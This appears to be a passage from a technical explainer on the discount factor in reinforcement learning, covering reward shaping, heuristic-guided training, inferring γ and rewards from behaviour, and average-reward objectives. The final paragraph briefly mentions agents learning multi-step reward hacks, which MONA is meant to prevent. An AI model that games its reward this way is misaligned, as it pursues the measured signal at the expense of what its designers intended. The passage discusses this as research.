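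One method converts any reward into this kind of potential, but according to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), later work showed that it preserves the optimal choice only for the first action of an episode.

Exploration bonuses are harder to convert, because they usually depend on everything the agent has seen so far. One approach pays the bonuses during the episode and takes them all back on the last step. For an episode of N steps, the last reward has a weight of γᴺ⁻¹. If the bonuses have a discounted total of U, the last step must therefore subtract

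U/γᴺ⁻¹

Forbes and colleagues tested this in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are so rare that agents need exploration bonuses to find them. Episodes could last 4,500 steps and γ for the bonuses was 0.99, so the final penalty could be more than 10¹⁹ times U. The agents almost immediately learned never to move and scored no points. The method had worked in earlier tests with episodes of up to 640 steps, where the penalty was at most about 600 times U. At γ = 0.999, the penalty after even 4,500 steps would be only about 90 times U.

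Taking each bonus back sooner keeps the multiplier small. With a delay of one step, the multiplier is 1/γ, or about 1.01. This was the best delay that Forbes and colleagues found, but the agents still scored lower than agents that kept their bonuses. Fading the bonuses out by the middle of training also preserves the optimal policies in theory, but scores dropped as the bonuses approached zero.

Their own method adjusts a bonus only if it would change which actions are best. It uses separate estimates of future ordinary rewards and future bonuses. If an action is worse than the agent's current policy by ordinary rewards alone, the method lowers its bonus just enough to keep it worse. If the action is at least as good, the method raises its bonus where necessary. The total bonus can then depend on what the agent does, which potential-based shaping doesn't allow.

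In 20 runs per version, all three versions of the method scored higher on average than agents with unmodified bonuses. The difference was statistically significant for the one that introduced the corrections gradually (p = 0.038). The proof that the method preserves optimal policies assumes accurate value estimates and a training algorithm that settles only on policies that no small change would improve.

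This method also depends on γ. To decide how much to adjust a bonus, it compares the future bonuses expected from the current state with γ times those expected from the next state. If this γ differed from the agent's own, the correction would be too large or too small, and a worse action could look better.

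## Can a change of discount factor be undone by changing the reward?

Changing the reward can undo a change of discount factor, but the designer must first know the optimal value function, which usually requires solving the original problem. Shaping with the wrong discount factor leaves a bonus that can distort behavior, but if the potential is the optimal value function, this bonus exactly offsets the difference in discounting.

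Suppose an agent should behave as if its discount factor were γ, but it actually discounts by γ′. Let V be the optimal value function at γ. The designer adds this to the reward for each action:

(γ − γ′) · E[V(s′)]

Here E averages over the possible next states s′. If V is also the value function of the new problem, an action with an ordinary reward of r is worth

r + (γ − γ′)E[V(s′)] + γ′E[V(s′)] = r + γE[V(s′)]

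This equals the action's original value, so V satisfies the new Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution when γ′ is below 1, so every action keeps its value and the same actions are optimal.

For example, an agent in state A can stay there for 0 points, or pay 4 points to move to state B, where it earns 1 point per step forever. By the investment rule, the switching point is 0.8. At γ = 0.9, B is worth 10 and A is worth 5, so the agent moves. At γ′ = 0.5, moving is worth −3, so it stays. The designer can make the impatient agent move by adding 0.4 times the value of the next state:

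| Action | Original reward | Bonus | New reward | Value at γ′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Move to B | −4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

The last column assumes that the agent chooses optimally afterward, and it matches the original values at γ = 0.9.

The gaps between whole policies do change. Each step in A loses 0.5 points compared with moving. An agent that stays forever loses 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 points in the original problem, but only 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1 point in the new one.

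Turner and colleagues prove a version of this result in an appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Their rewards depend only on the current state, so they use the new reward

R′(s) = V(s) − γ′ · maxₐ E[V(s′)]

All actions in a state then earn the same immediate reward, so the best action is the one that leads to the highest expected V. Multiplying that expectation by γ′ instead of γ doesn't change which action is best, as long as both are above 0.

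The new rewards work only in the environment for which the designer calculated them. Suppose B later pays 0.2 points per step instead of 1, while the bonuses stay the same. An agent with γ = 0.9 and the original rewards should now stay in A. The agent with γ′ = 0.5 and the bonuses still moves, because moving is worth 4.2 and staying forever is worth 4. Correct potential-based shaping, by contrast, doesn't change which behavior is optimal in any environment.

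### Making γ irrelevant

The designer can go further and use V as the potential, giving the agent a total reward of

r + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

The first two terms add up to the value of the action, and V(s) is the value of the best action. Optimal actions therefore earn 0 and all others earn less. In the example, moving to B earns −4 + 9 − 5 = 0, staying in B earns 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and staying in A earns 0 + 4.5 − 5 = −0.5.

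With these rewards, the same policies are optimal at every discount factor, including 0. An agent that looks only at the next reward and a very patient agent both avoid the −0.5. Every state now has an optimal value of 0, which meets Feinberg and He's condition for γ not to affect which policies are optimal.

The γ in the shaping formula has to stay at 0.9, even if the agent's discount factor is different. If the designer changed it to 0.5 to match an agent whose discount factor is 0.5, the shaping theorem would apply, and staying in A would remain optimal for that agent.

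The formula requires V, but someone who knows V exactly can already find the best action by looking one step ahead. The formula is useful when a designer has only a rough idea of V.

### Using a guess instead

*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) replaces V with a guess h, called a heuristic. The agent trains with a lower discount factor γ′ and receives an extra reward of (γ − γ′)h(s′) on each step. During training, γ′ rises toward γ, so the extra reward fades and the agent ends up with the original problem.

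Only differences between states matter in h, because adding a constant to it adds a constant to every reward. In the example, the true difference between B and A is 5 points. The agent moves to B if the guessed difference is above (4 − 5γ′)/(0.9 − γ′):

| Agent's γ′ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed difference must exceed | 4.44 | 3.75 | 2.50 | 0.45 |

The heuristic has to be more accurate the more the agent relies on it. Above γ′ = 0.8, the agent moves even if the heuristic is 0 everywhere.

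Cheng and colleagues prove a general limit on the error. If h is within ε of V in every state, after adding the best constant, then a policy that is optimal for the modified problem loses at most

((1 − γ′)/(1 − γ))² · ε

With γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.5, the limit is 25ε. If the guessed difference is 3.75, ε is 0.625 and the limit is 15.6 points, while an agent that stays in A loses 5 points. With γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.9, the limit is 100ε.

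A heuristic can be far below the optimal values and still lead to the optimal policy. In a chain of ten states, Cheng and colleagues tested the value functions of a randomly moving agent and a shortsighted agent as heuristics for an agent whose γ they had cut from 0.9 to 0.45. The random agent did worse than the shortsighted one from the starting state, but its values rose and fell along the chain much as the optimal ones did. Only the random agent's value function led to the optimal policy.

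Overestimates are more dangerous because an agent can repeatedly visit an overrated state to collect the bonus. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend "improvable" heuristics, for which looking one step ahead never lowers the estimate for the best action. The possible loss then depends only on how far the heuristic underestimates the states along the optimal path.

They tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs per setting. For a reaching task, they based the heuristic on the arm's distance from its target. For the other four, they used a neural network trained on data from partly trained agents. The method generally sped up learning, although the gain was small on one task and the agent may have settled on a worse policy on another. Lowering γ with a heuristic of 0 did not help. Potential-based shaping with the same heuristics and the full γ did worse than no shaping.

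The comparison somewhat favors the new method. Cheng and colleagues tuned the learning rate and γ of the standard algorithm for each task, then tuned two further settings that only their method has.

### Inferring γ from behavior

An observer who knows the rewards can sometimes use an agent's behavior to narrow the range of its possible γ. In the taxi example, if a driver is acting optimally by cruising in town A and using the stand in B and C, the driver's γ must be between 0.52 and 0.79.

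*What is Your Discount Factor?* (Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, 2024) gives an algorithm for finding this range, based on Smallwood's result that the optimal policies on either side of a switching point differ in only one state. So at each end of the range, other than 0 or 1, the observed policy must tie with a policy that differs from it in one state. With 100 states and 10 actions, that leaves 900 policies to check instead of 10¹⁰⁰. The algorithm finds the values of γ at which these ties occur, keeps those where the observed policy is optimal, and tests a point between each neighboring pair.

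One policy usually fits a wide range of γ values, but policies from several environments can narrow that range. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues simulated agents with γ = 0.9 and changed the rewards and transition probabilities 20 times. After each change, they calculated which values of γ fitted the agent's new policy and kept only those that also fitted every earlier one.

| States | Actions | Final range for γ |
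|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.90 to 0.90 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.87 to 0.91 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.90 to 0.90 |

These conditions were favorable because the agents were exactly optimal and the observer knew the rewards, the transition probabilities and the whole policy. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues extend the method to nearly optimal agents, but allowing for mistakes widens the range. If the taxi driver might be losing up to 1% of the best possible return, the upper end rises from 0.79 to about 0.83.

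An observer who doesn't know the rewards can't learn γ from a single environment, because any policy that is optimal at one γ is also optimal at any other γ under suitably changed rewards, as the example with states A and B showed.

### Inferring rewards with the wrong γ

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behavior. The observer has to assume a value of γ, and even a small error in that value can matter.

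Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 is next to a goal worth 1 point, and waiting earns nothing. The agent finishes at once. An observer who assumes γ = 0.89 could explain this with a reward of 1,001 for finishing and 110 per step for waiting. At 0.89, waiting forever is worth 110/0.11 = 1,000, so finishing is better. At the agent's real γ of 0.9, waiting forever is worth 1,100, so an agent with these inferred rewards would never finish.

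The inferred rewards are the true ones shaped with a potential of −1,000 and γ = 0.89. Shaping doesn't affect behavior at the γ used in the formula, so the observer can't rule out the inferred rewards. A closer guess at γ doesn't solve the problem. If the observer assumes 0.899, the same potential gives 101 points per step for waiting, so waiting forever is worth 1,000 at 0.899 but 1,010 at 0.9.

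In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that an observer who assumes the wrong γ generally can't guarantee that the inferred rewards have the same optimal policies as the true ones. The result holds for the standard models of behavior in any environment where actions affect what happens next. At the time, they presumed that a nearly correct γ would lead to similar policies.

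In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. They show that if the assumed γ is even slightly wrong, the error in the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. By contrast, misjudging how randomly the agent acts does no harm in the standard models of noisy behavior.

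This is a worst-case result. An observer who prefers small or simple rewards would probably choose 1 for finishing and 0 for waiting in the example above, and would be right. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might help, as long as the true ones are still included.

In their earlier paper, Skalse and Abate argue that γ does not affect which policies are optimal if, for example, the reward is zero except on one transition. This is true if transitions are deterministic, because the best the agent can do is reach a positive reward as quickly as possible. It can be false if transitions are random. Suppose one route to the reward takes one step but leads to a dead end half the time, and another takes three steps and always succeeds. If the agent can collect the reward only once, the short route is better when γ is below about 0.71, and the long route is better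 when γ is above it.

### Learning from two discount factors

Observing agents with the same rewards but different discount factors can remove much of this ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that receive a bonus for acting randomly. Such an agent takes every action some of the time and better actions more often. Its choices therefore show how much better one action is than another, but not how much of the difference comes from immediate rewards and how much from later ones.

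Take the agent with states A and B again, and give the randomness bonus a weight of 1. Let x be the reward for staying in A and y the reward for moving, both measured relative to the reward in B. If the agent moves with probability p on each step, its behavior implies that

x = (1 − γ)(y − ln p) + ln(1 − p)

This follows because each action's value equals the state's value plus the log of the action's probability. If rewards are measured relative to B's reward, B has a value of 0 and moving has a value of y, so A has a value of y − ln p. Staying has a value of x + γ(y − ln p), which must equal A's value plus ln(1 − p).

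With the original rewards, an agent with γ = 0.9 moves 44.1% of the time, which gives x = 0.1y − 0.5. Infinitely many pairs of rewards satisfy this equation. An agent with γ = 0.5 moves 4.5% of the time, which gives x = 0.5y + 1.5. The only pair that satisfies both equations is x = −1 and y = −5, the true rewards relative to B.

Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can infer the rewards, up to an added constant, from how agents behave under two different discount factors, as long as the actions differ enough in where they lead. In a task that never ends, the constant doesn't affect behavior. The observer has to know both discount factors and how strongly the agents favor randomness.

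The method works best if the two discount factors are far apart. In the example, an error of 0.01 in the constant term of one equation shifts the estimate of y by 0.025. If the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89, the two equations would be nearly the same, and that error would shift the estimate by 1.

### Is γ part of the goal?

Different combinations of γ and rewards can produce the same behavior, so watching an agent may not show whether its γ is part of its goal. Whether it is depends on why someone chose that γ.

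The case for treating γ as part of the goal is strongest when γ reflects something real, such as an interest rate or the chance that the task will end. Using another γ would then change the problem being solved.

But designers often choose γ because it makes learning easier. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue against this practice in tasks that never end, such as managing a warehouse's inventory. They recommend maximizing the average reward per step instead.

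Their main argument concerns agents that can't represent every policy. In a large environment, an agent has to treat many states alike, for instance because it uses a neural network of limited size. An optimal policy is usually defined as one that is best from every state, and the agent may not be able to represent any such policy.

Suppose an agent alternates between states X and Y whatever it does, and can't tell them apart. Action 1 earns 1 point in X and nothing in Y. Action 2 earns nothing in X and 1.5 points in Y. At γ = 0.5, the returns are:

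| Policy | From X | From Y | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Always action 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |

The first policy is better from X and the second from Y, and no mixture of the actions is best from both. Judged by average reward, action 2 is clearly best.

One reply is to score each policy by its discounted return from the agent's starting state. This also gives a clear answer, but Naik and colleagues object that it puts too much weight on the beginning of a task that never ends. They instead consider weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. The score is then the average reward divided by 1 − γ, so γ no longer affects the ranking. In the table, the two policies score 1 and 1.5 at γ = 0.5, twice their average rewards.

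The objection to using the starting state is weaker when γ describes a real feature of the problem. An owner who faces an interest rate cares more about the early years, and a task with a 1% chance of ending on each step probably won't last for thousands of steps.

Another reply is to raise γ. In the example, action 2 is better from both states once γ is above 2/3. In any finite MDP, policies that are optimal when γ is close enough to 1 also maximize average reward. Naik and colleagues answer that nobody knows in advance how close is enough, and that most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues cite a general formula for a value that is always sufficient, but it is far too high to use. With ten states and a bound of 10 on the size of the numbers in the problem, it is within about 10⁻²²⁰ of 1. The value needed can be much lower, such as 0.79 in the taxi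 problem.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) makes a similar case against discounting and notes that raising γ works particularly well when action gaps are large. An action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. In state A, the gap between moving and staying is 0.5 at γ = 0.9, or 10% of the state's value. At γ = 0.999, the gap is 0.995 but the state's value is 995, so an agent has to distinguish values that differ by 0.1%.

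Average reward has a drawback too, because it ignores anything that happens only a finite number of times. An agent that maximizes it would give up 4 million points to move from A to B as readily as 4, since either loss averages to zero over an endless future. The agent would also never sell off a fish stock that keeps growing, however slow the growth. Someone who cares how long an investment takes to pay off needs some form of discounting.

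Naik and colleagues accept that discounting may still be useful inside an algorithm. Cheng and colleagues use it this way, with the original γ defining the task and the lower γ′ only making training easier. MONA, the training method that sets γ to 0, instead uses discounting to change what the agent aims for. Adding back the missing future value, as in the formula at the start of this section, would restore the incentive for the multi-step hacks that MONA is meant to prevent.
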